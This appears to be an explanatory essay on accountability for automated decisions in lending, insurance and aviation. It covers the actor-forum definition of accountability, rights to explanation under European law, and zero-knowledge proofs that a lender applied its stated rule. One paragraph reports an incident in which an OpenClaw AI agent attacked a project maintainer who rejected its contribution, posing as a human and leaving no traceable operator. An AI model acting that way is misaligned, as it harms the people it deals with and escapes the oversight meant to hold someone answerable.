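# Accountability for Machine Decisions: Explanation, Verification, Records and Results in Banking, Insurance and Aviation

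## What it takes to hold someone to account for a machine's decision

Accountability for machine decisions concerns who must answer when a computer system decides something that affects people, and what the answer must contain. Lenders use statistical models to accept or refuse loan applications, insurers use them to price policies and sort claims, and on many airliners software moves the control surfaces. When one of these decisions goes wrong, or looks wrong, some people ask the firm behind it for the reasons, while others want proof that the system followed the right rule, a record of what it did, or figures on how such decisions usually turn out. Regulators of banks, insurers and aircraft makers were asking for such answers long before the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI), so these industries have had time to learn how useful each kind of answer is.

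The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces its roots to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today, citizens call the authorities to account. The word has also broadened to include transparency, fairness, efficiency and integrity, and Bovens compares it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes a narrow definition, which much of the later writing on AI has adopted.

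### A relation between two parties

On that definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body entitled to question the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

All of these parts matter. A lender that posts an account of its scoring model on its website has informed people, but no particular person or body can question it. A lender that answers a regulator's questions comes closer to being held to account, but still falls short if it knows the regulator can neither act nor influence anyone who can. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The definition uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone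 but still obtain redress for complainants.

Bovens had European public institutions in mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his definition to machine learning and derives four questions from it that someone must answer for each system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on language models, also makes explicit the standards by which the forum judges.

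That last element causes trouble when people disagree about standards. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, imagines a credit-rating algorithm designed to widen access to credit, curb the whims of loan officers and reduce defaults. It achieves all three but still treats certain people unfairly. Whether the lender has answered well depends on whether the forum judges intentions, actions or results, and accountability cannot settle which of these it should judge. On Lechterman's view, the main purpose of accountability is to check compliance with standards already agreed. Some disputes about evidence are therefore really disputes about standards, and more documentation will not end them.

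### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Transparency is the most common of three related terms often used in place of accountability. A forum needs information to hold someone to account, so transparency helps, but Bovens points out that it does not by itself involve scrutiny by any specific forum. It may also fail to inform people. Lechterman recalls that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

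Responsibility concerns the link between an actor and an outcome. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to accountability. On one prominent view, a person must be responsible for something before they can be accountable for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 article on computerised society began much of this debate, held that people may also have to answer for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Her version fits a bank better, because its directors have to answer for a particular refusal even though they may have had no hand in it and been unable to foresee it.

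Liability is narrower again. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the word in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, for the adverse legal implications of an action or a failure to act. Liability can arise without any account being given. Under strict liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer reached the design decision. A firm can also explain itself at length to an ombudsman and owe nothing in law.

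### Why the firm answers and the machine does not

A scoring model cannot be the actor in this relation. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test and finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, have a discussion with it or sanction it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, draw on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions under which, they argue, no effort can produce accountability unless the arrangement itself changes. One group of conditions comes from the machine, because nobody can sue or imprison it and it feels no remorse.

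Nguyen and colleagues tried the list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and other software), and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used a human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. That is a real accountability failure, but they picked the case as an illustration, and the count is a poor guide to a licensed bank, which has a name, an address, assets and a supervisor that can restrict its business.

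Machine decisions at a bank raise the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A data vendor may supply the credit files and a software company the model, while one team sets the cutoff and another approves it. Bovens describes several ways for outsiders to assign responsibility. They can treat the organisation as a single actor and let it sort out blame internally, hold the person at the top to account for everything below, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers judging individuals the fairest basis for punishment. Treating the organisation as the actor is the most practical approach for outsiders, and courts and administrative bodies often do it.

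Firms are tempted to blame the computer instead. Cooper and colleagues revisit Nissenbaum's warnings about this, along with her complaint about "ownership without liability", where companies profit from software but disclaim responsibility for its harms. California has barred one form of the excuse. Since 1 January 2026, under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law leaves unresolved a difficulty that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised in *AB 316* (2025), when it examined the bill: systems that learn can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, and courts may struggle to apply liability rules that depend on foreseeability and blame.

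Some people would rather make the machine itself a party to the accountability relationship. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes research on software agents that could give accounts, demand them from others and improve through the exchange. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee that rule out legal personhood for AI. It argues that if an advanced agent with its own goals causes harm, a victim may be unable to prove that any particular human was negligent, whereas an agent that owned property would have something to lose. The commentary grants that today's language models probably should not have legal personhood and that granting it could weaken human accountability. The proposal currently has little relevance to lending, pricing and flight control. A credit model owns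 no property, and if a regulator orders its deletion, the lender bears the cost.

### Who is asking

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 50,000 loan applications in a year. It approves 30,000 and refuses 20,000. The model predicts that 4% of the approved loans, or 1,200, will default. One of the refused applicants complains.

The applicant wants to contest the refusal. If the credit file contains someone else's debt, the applicant wants the lender to correct the error and decide again. If the file is right, the applicant may want to know what to change before applying elsewhere. The other 49,999 applications matter to the applicant only if some of them looked the same and got a different result.

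The bank's supervisor, by contrast, must decide whether to let the lender keep using the model, perhaps with corrections, and it can learn very little from a single refusal. It cares whether about 1,200 loans do default, whether anyone competent tested the model, and whether the lender would notice if the model began to fail. Granting permission does not quite fit Bovens's definition of accountability, which concerns past conduct, because a regulator that approves a system before anyone uses it is exercising control in advance. But control and accountability overlap when the firm must justify the system to get approval and answer for it again once the results come in.

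A court decides whether one party must compensate another, so it needs evidence about a particular act and a particular harm. An accident investigator, a role more common in aviation than in lending, also examines a particular event, but does so to prevent the next one. This aim is close to what Bovens calls the learning purpose of accountability, alongside democratic control and the prevention of abuses of power. The public, including the press and interest groups, may want to know whether lenders should use such models at all. It is usually in the weakest position because it often lacks any formal power to judge a firm or impose consequences and must work through legislators, regulators or public embarrassment.

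An organisation faces several forums that want different information and apply different criteria, so satisfying one does not satisfy the others. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes". Lechterman cites a finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The invented lender could likewise have extensive records of model tests that satisfy its supervisor but no explanation to give the applicant.

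### What the lender can offer as evidence

The lender could give the applicant an explanation, which is an understandable account of the factors that led to the refusal and what would have changed it. If the model is too complex for people to read, the lender has to compute the explanation afterwards with a separate method, and may get it wrong. The lender could also offer verification, which is proof or systematic checking that the system followed a stated rule, such as applying the same cutoff to all 50,000 applications. Or it could produce an audit trail, which is a record, made at the time of the decision, of the inputs, the model version, the steps and the people involved.

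Accounting-style controls are based on those used in financial reporting. The staff who build the model do not also approve it, someone checks the 50,000 decisions in the log against the letters that went out, and an independent auditor tests both controls. Outcome monitoring means judging the system by statistics on how its decisions turn out, for example by comparing the number of defaults with the predicted 1,200, without explaining any single decision.

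*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), an early and much-cited comparison of such tools, came from a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard. It concentrates on explanation, then compares it with two alternatives, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. An explanation, as the paper defines it, only has to answer one or more of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. A lender can often answer these by varying the inputs and watching the output, without examining the model's internal workings or revealing trade secrets.

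Building systems that explain their decisions takes engineering work, which burdens small companies most, and may push a firm towards a less accurate system because people can understand it. Statistical evidence avoids these problems. A record of fewer safety incidents than human pilots might show that an automatic landing system is reliable, and some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate data. But such evidence cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case. Theoretical guarantees are proofs about the system, like those that let people trust encryption without an explanation or a track record. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call these guarantees "a form of perfect accountability", available only where someone can specify the problem cleanly, which is often impossible in real settings.

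| Tool | Where it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Problem and solution both allow full formalisation; the gold standard in such cases | Anything that resists formalisation, which covers most cases |
| Statistical evidence | Outcomes allow full formalisation and strict liability is acceptable; society can wait for some bad outcomes and measure them | The objective resists full formalisation in advance |
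| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems, with unclear objectives and possibly faulty inputs | Situations where other forms of accountability are not possible |

The last cell nearly contradicts the paper's suggestion elsewhere that explanation might be the only available tool for hard-to-formalise problems. The cell would fit the paper's argument better without the "not", since explanation is expensive and a firm has less need of it where a proof or good statistics would do. The rest of the table fits the lender's case well. The lender can prove that its program applied the cutoff correctly, but not that the applicant would have defaulted, because no formal specification of a person's future exists. It can count defaults, if the supervisor is willing to wait for them. Neither helps an applicant who suspects a mistake in the file, and the table recommends explanation for mistaken inputs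 of this sort.

The table has no separate row for audit trails or accounting-style controls. Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss records as something explanation needs. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually supply them later if a patient sues, but an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions, so its designers must decide in advance what it will keep. Doshi-Velez and colleagues advise them to store enough data to reconstruct and probe each decision afterwards. The OECD principle treats records as more independent of explanation. It calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, and for audits where justified.

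The omission matters because every row of the table assumes that somebody can trust the lender's own material. A default count is accurate only if the ledger behind it is, and a proof about one version of a program is no use if the lender was running another. If the lender overwrote the applicant's credit data and updated the model in the months before the complaint, it can explain how its present model would treat the application today, but it cannot show that it refused the loan for the same reasons.

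## The case for explanation: reasons owed to the person affected

A lender may refuse an applicant because their credit file contains someone else's debt. The program could have applied the right cutoff, the log could have recorded the debt exactly as the credit bureau supplied it, and defaults could have matched the model's prediction. None of this would reveal the mistake, because only the applicant knows that the debt belongs to someone else. If the lender explains that existing debt was the main reason for the refusal, the applicant can spot the error and dispute it.

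Improper factors are harder for the applicant to detect. Suppose the file is accurate but the model marked the applicant down for their postcode. A copy of the file would show the correct postcode, but not that it had counted against them. They would learn this from an explanation, though they might not see that a postcode can stand in for race.

### A right based on self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without being told the charge. She compares him with teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of scores from a proprietary model that nobody could explain to them.

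She argues that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. It matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where others hold the authority and most of the knowledge. A borrower, for example, can choose between banks but may find it very hard to live without credit.

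Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. An important interest is not enough to justify such a limit. The interest must also be widespread and under threat, and the limit must protect it better than the alternatives would and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. In a Stanford HAI interview, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she says that a right allows an individual to object even if the system is better overall.

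Vredenburgh argues that evidence without an explanation is not enough for most people, because they cannot tell that a factor is objectionable unless they also know why the firm uses it. Kyle Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Evidence seems to have been enough in this case, since Behm never received an explanation, but Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if his father had not been a lawyer. She wants decision-makers to give the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, along with information about what generally helps people to satisfy it.

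Simple explanations may be useless, while detailed personal ones may be too expensive to produce or too difficult to follow. She therefore proposes a high-level description of the rules, plus free experts to help people use it, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how this could work. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

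The Australian example applies less well to a refused credit applicant. The fault there was in the rule, so a description of the rule exposed it, but a general account of credit scoring would not reveal a wrong entry in one person's file. Vredenburgh allows for this difference. She treats credit as an entitlement, for which the law may reasonably require an explanation of every adverse decision, and thinks lenders owe more personal explanations in societies where people depend heavily on credit.

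### A right based on trust

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base a similar conclusion on consent. People who give a company their data cannot know what a machine learning system will later do with it, so their initial consent is incomplete. They have to trust the company about uses that nobody can foresee. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards uniquely helps to assure that trust, and that informed consent therefore already includes a right to an explanation after the event. People who were harmed could use the explanation to seek redress, and others could use it to decide whether to opt out.

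Kim and Routledge use the example of the Apple Card, which Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's husband received a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge consider such a general answer inadequate, because a model can discriminate by sex without using sex as an input. Heinemeier Hansson needed to know which features had produced her limit.

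The trust argument applies to more cases than Vredenburgh's, including targeted advertising by companies that people could perhaps avoid. But "unique" seems too strong, since an independent auditor's report might also give people grounds for trust. An applicant who badly needs a loan also has little choice about handing over data.

### When a demand for reasons is reasonable

Neither argument requires an explanation for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify three conditions under which society expects one:

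- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses their own money need not explain their strategy, but one who loses a client's money may have to.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, usually because somebody could obtain compensation or improve later decisions.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The lender may never have checked the applicant's credit report, two apparently identical applicants may have received different answers, or the decision-maker may stand to gain from deciding badly.

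They treat these conditions as matters of degree. If an injury is serious and easy to put right, people may demand reasons on weaker suspicion.

A loan refusal easily meets the conditions about impact and usefulness. It may not meet the suspicion condition, because an applicant with a stranger's debt on file may suspect nothing until the lender gives its reasons. If lenders had to explain only to people who could already point to a mistake, they would miss many of the people explanations are supposed to help. US law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for refusals, whether or not the applicant suspects a mistake.

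### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

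Neither article contains the word "explanation." Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, and scholars argued for years about how much weight this carried. Kim and Routledge recount the dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi held that the GDPR required only a general account of the system before any decision, while Selbst and Powles thought that it also supported explanations afterwards.

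The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already told her enough.

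Dun & Bradstreet had supplied the assessment, and the phone company had turned CK away. The Court had already addressed this division of roles in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. It held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

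In CK's case the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism worked and the result for the person concerned. The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, however complex the operations are. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could make little use of either. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

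An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive information including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation, and left much of the checking to others. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. This review matters in a case like CK's, where the account she received appeared to contradict the decision.

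*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026), a survey of law and policy, concludes that the European right to an explanation "now has content". The right still has gaps. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that many decisions fall outside the GDPR rule because they are not "solely" automated, and that the rule's predecessor had almost no effect in practice. A lender might also fall outside the rule if its staff seriously reconsider each score before refusing anyone.

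The EU's AI Act covers part of this gap. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human was also involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

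It is less clear when lenders must comply. DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the main duties for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. When the amendments were still a proposal, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* described the delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026, before the Act's logging duties. A lender could reply that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so the right has little practical effect until those rules apply.

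Both laws focus on what happened in the decision. Vredenburgh also wants the lender to say why its criteria are appropriate.

### Is there really such a right?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations are sometimes important, but deny that people generally have a right to them. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation grounded in public reason (roughly, the idea that those with power over people must justify it in terms that everyone could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than other measures at achieving its defenders' aims.

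The refused applicant would benefit most from an explanation of the specific decision. One objection is that the applicant may not need it, because the GDPR separately entitles people to see their personal data, and an applicant who reads the credit file may find the stranger's debt without knowing how the model works. This objection is good if the file is short. It is weaker if the lender holds hundreds of entries, and it fails if the data are right but the model used them improperly. A lender might also offer an appeal instead of reasons, but Vredenburgh replies that an appeals process does little for people who do not know whether they should appeal.

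Whether an applicant can get an explanation depends on what they are asking for. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people often want the reasons behind a decision so that they can judge its fairness, and that such reasons may be difficult or impossible to extract from an opaque system. Taylor would look at outcomes instead. But a lender can remove a disputed debt from the application, run it again and see whether the result changes. This gives the applicant useful information even if the model has no reasons in the philosophical sense.

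Some systems may still be impossible to simplify accurately, and Vredenburgh admits that a misleading simplification could create an illusion of understanding. Where the stakes are high and such a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid it if people had no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. But she acknowledges that complex models can help to distribute benefits fairly, and a lender that gave one up might refuse some people it would have accepted with the model.

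The public reason version fits a government better than a private lender. A published defence of the scoring policy might satisfy it, even if no one wrote to the applicant. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, favours something like this for public bodies, a "system-level justification" that citizens can test against politically agreed standards. Such a justification would help people argue about whether lenders should use postcodes, but it would not reveal that a debt on the applicant's record belonged to someone else. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, prefer algorithms that help people understand why a decision is correct, which might serve the applicant better. If the lender says the refusal is correct because of a large debt, the applicant can answer that the debt is not theirs.

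A higher-level explanation of the whole system is probably the easiest kind to provide. It worked for the Australian welfare claimants but would have done little for Jamie Heinemeier Hansson. Karlan and Kugelberg seem right that it is not the best remedy for a mistake in a single file.

They also object that defenders demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy. Vredenburgh has a good answer, since her argument applies equally to opaque human bureaucracies. The objection is stronger against Article 22 of the GDPR, which singles out automated decisions.

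The dispute is narrower for lending than the paper's title suggests. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. If wrong entries caused even one in a hundred of the hypothetical lender's 20,000 annual refusals, they would affect 200 people a year, all dealing with the same firm. A legislature can require lenders to give reasons, as the United States does, without recognising a general right to explanation.

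Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, also reject a general right to explanation based on self-advocacy alone. They argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are reliable and open to independent checking. These demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go. Cordasco and Véliz think legality, fairness and trust can still justify detailed explanations in particular settings. Credit scoring may suffer less from this conflict than choosing a research director, because the lender knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment.

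An applicant who receives an explanation may still be unable to check it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a borrower who is told that she was refused because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She may have no evidence to challenge those reasons, so the paper argues that people should have access to evidence before they reach a court. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", which means advice on how to get a better result, such as paying off a loan. If the applicant's file includes another person's loan by mistake, following that advice would mean paying a debt she does not owe.

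Vredenburgh herself has since raised a different doubt in the abstract of her talk *What should we explain with explainable AI?* (PhilTech Talks). She says that lenders should explain how the model works because credit is so useful to people, but that the right to an explanation seems "objectionably inegalitarian" in consumer credit. It could be inegalitarian, for example, if people with savings can act on advice to reduce their debts but poorer applicants cannot.

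### Explanations and blame

Explanations may also change whom people blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) discuss post hoc explanations, which a firm computes after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems making bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They argue that a system that appears to give reasons may look even more like an agent that deserves blame, and so may draw attention away from the company that designed it.

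The people subject to the decision may also get some of the blame. When a lender writes that it would have approved the loan had the applicant's debt been smaller, it suggests that the applicant caused the refusal and can fix it. But the lender chose the cutoff, and the applicant may be unable to pay down the debt any sooner. Lima and colleagues call this a false impression of control and warn that designers could exploit it to escape responsibility. Pamuk similarly objects that when governments advise people on what to change, they treat the unfavourable decision as the individual's problem and leave the rules alone.

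Lima and colleagues base this argument on existing research on blame and explanation. They did not test whether refused borrowers blame themselves more after receiving reasons. They still regard explainable systems as necessary, but prefer models that people can understand directly, together with regulation that keeps designers responsible. European law already puts the duty to explain on an organisation, which makes it harder to present the machine as answerable. Wording could also help. A lender that writes "we refused your application because our policy excludes people with debts above this level" names both the decision-maker and the rule, so the applicant can dispute either the debt or the policy.

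## The case for verification: proof that the right rule was applied

An applicant who is told which rule led to a refusal still has to take the lender's word that the rule existed before they applied and that it was applied to everyone else.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. If a model learned its rule from data, the code shows only the learning method, not the rule. An applicant who understood all of the code could still wonder whether the lender had run that program on their application. Publication could also let applicants game the score and competitors copy it, and rerunning other people's decisions would require access to their financial records.

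Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, had already suggested asking instead for a way to check that officials carried out an algorithm correctly in a particular case. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, his blog post about airport security, distinguishes this from knowing what the algorithm is. A day later, on the blog Freedom to Tinker, he called a public algorithm "accountable" if "a skeptical member of the public" can verify after the fact that a particular output was correct. Suppose airport staff search everyone on a secret list, plus 5% of other travellers at random. Felten argued that cryptography could let a traveller confirm that her selection followed this rule without revealing whether she was on the list. He conceded to a reader that frequent flyers could work out whether they were on the list from how often staff searched them.

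Felten uses "accountable" in a narrower sense than Bovens does. Another reader made roughly this complaint, arguing that travellers who could check the selection rule still could not sue the staff who searched them.

### The same rule for everyone

Kroll and colleagues start from "procedural regularity", which means that decisions come from an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. The lender can announce that it has fixed a rule without revealing what the rule is. They connect the idea to due process in US law, which requires rules to be general rather than aimed at one person. For a computer system, they break it into four assurances:

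- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the rule, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The timing matters because a rule can single someone out without naming them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that adds weight to a certain postcode, gender and birth month, which may be enough to pick out one person.

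### How a lender could prove it

Suppose the hypothetical lender, with its 50,000 applications a year, wants to give these assurances and keep its model secret. Before the year begins, it computes a cryptographic commitment to the model and the cutoff. A commitment is a short string of data. Nobody can work out the model or cutoff from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different model or cutoff that matches it. The lender publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. It keeps the model and an opening key that would let someone else confirm which model and cutoff it committed to.

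When the lender decides an application, it makes two more commitments, one to the applicant's data and one to the decision. It then issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, run on the committed data, gives the committed decision. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the systems researchers have built for machine learning, the lender turns the model's arithmetic into equations and the checker tests them at points the lender could not have predicted, so a lender that had faked a step would almost certainly fail.

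The applicant can run the check on a computer. If the lender also hands over the opening keys for the applicant's own data and decision, the applicant can see exactly what went into the model. A regulator can confirm that all 50,000 proofs refer to the same January commitment, and so that the lender applied the same rule to everyone. If a complaint reaches court, the judge can order the lender to reveal the rule it committed to.

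Such a proof might have helped CK, the Austrian customer whose credit agency sent her a favourable score and claimed trade secrecy over the rest. It could have let her check whether that score came from the rule used to refuse her, while the agency kept its formula secret.

Proof that the right rule was applied helps less when an applicant's file wrongly includes a stranger's debt, because the applicant would find the mistake only by reading the data. Kroll and colleagues also admit that it is harder to prove that the inputs match the real applicants. A lottery operator, for example, could add invented entrants.

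### Verifiable randomness

A lender might randomly choose which refusals a member of staff reviews. A dishonest lender could then pick the refusals itself and claim the choice was random, since any selection that chance could have produced looks legitimate. It could also rerun the program until it got a selection it liked.

Kroll and colleagues examine this problem in the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department's software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same result. Officials initially announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery after programming errors, and some applicants suspected the government picked its favourites.

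The proposed remedy is to derive every random choice from one recorded number, called a seed. The seed could combine a number the applicant supplies, a number the department committed to in advance, and a value from a public source such as the random "beacon" run by the US standards agency NIST. No single party could steer the result, and anyone with the seed and the other inputs could repeat the draw. The department would also have to fix the order of the applicants beforehand. Otherwise, it could reorder them until the people it wanted matched the winning numbers.

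### One decision, or every possible decision

A proof that the lender ran its stated model on one application covers only that application. Suppose a supervisor wants to know that a higher income, with everything else equal, can never turn an approval into a refusal. Even 50,000 such proofs would not establish this, because the exception might be someone who has not yet applied.

For that, the lender needs software verification, which uses logic to prove how a program behaves "under all conditions", as Kroll and colleagues put it. Aircraft makers such as Airbus already use it. It is expensive, and someone must first state precisely the property to be proved.

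A less demanding test checks individual applicants. The lender's program could compute each decision twice, the second time with the applicant's sex reversed, and prove that the two results match. That would show that the recorded sex made no difference to this applicant. But it is a weak test of discrimination, since a model that never receives the applicant's sex passes automatically.

Supervisors may care more about how a model treats different groups. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prove this in *ZK-SR117*, using public US mortgage data from 2022. They trained a simple model with four inputs, including income and loan amount, and proved the size of the gap between its approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and made one proof for each. The proofs gave a gap of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the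 full test data of about 102,000 applications.

Such a proof is useful only if the sample is large. In simulations with a permitted gap of 5 points, a check on 1,024 applications detected a true gap of 7 points only 13% of the time, while a check on 32,768 detected it 89% of the time.

The bank must not choose the sample either. Uddin and colleagues propose that the examiner select it using a number from a public beacon, after the bank has committed to the full set of applications. They have not built that part, and used a fixed published string instead. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same order for language models. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test.

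### What the proofs cost

Making a proof takes much longer than checking one, and proofs for language models have been very slow to make. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The paper also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, another proof system, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to compute the commitments.

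The 2026 figures are lower, though they cover different tasks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a measurement of zkLLM on the seven-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2, an older family of much smaller language models.

| Source | Model | What one proof covers | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Four-input credit model | Approval counts for 1,024 applications | About 4 seconds |
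| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One pass over 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

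The rows are not directly comparable, partly because the GPT-2 tests used 32 processor threads, while Liang and colleagues used a graphics card. They also added up times for separate parts of the calculation, on artificial data, rather than timing a complete proof. Their figures leave out the developer's one-time commitment to the model, which would take roughly half an hour for the largest model. Checking took less than half a second.

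These computing times look manageable for a lender. Even if each of the 50,000 applications needed its own four-second proof, the proofs would take about 56 hours of computing a year. At 131 seconds each, they would take one graphics card about 76 days.

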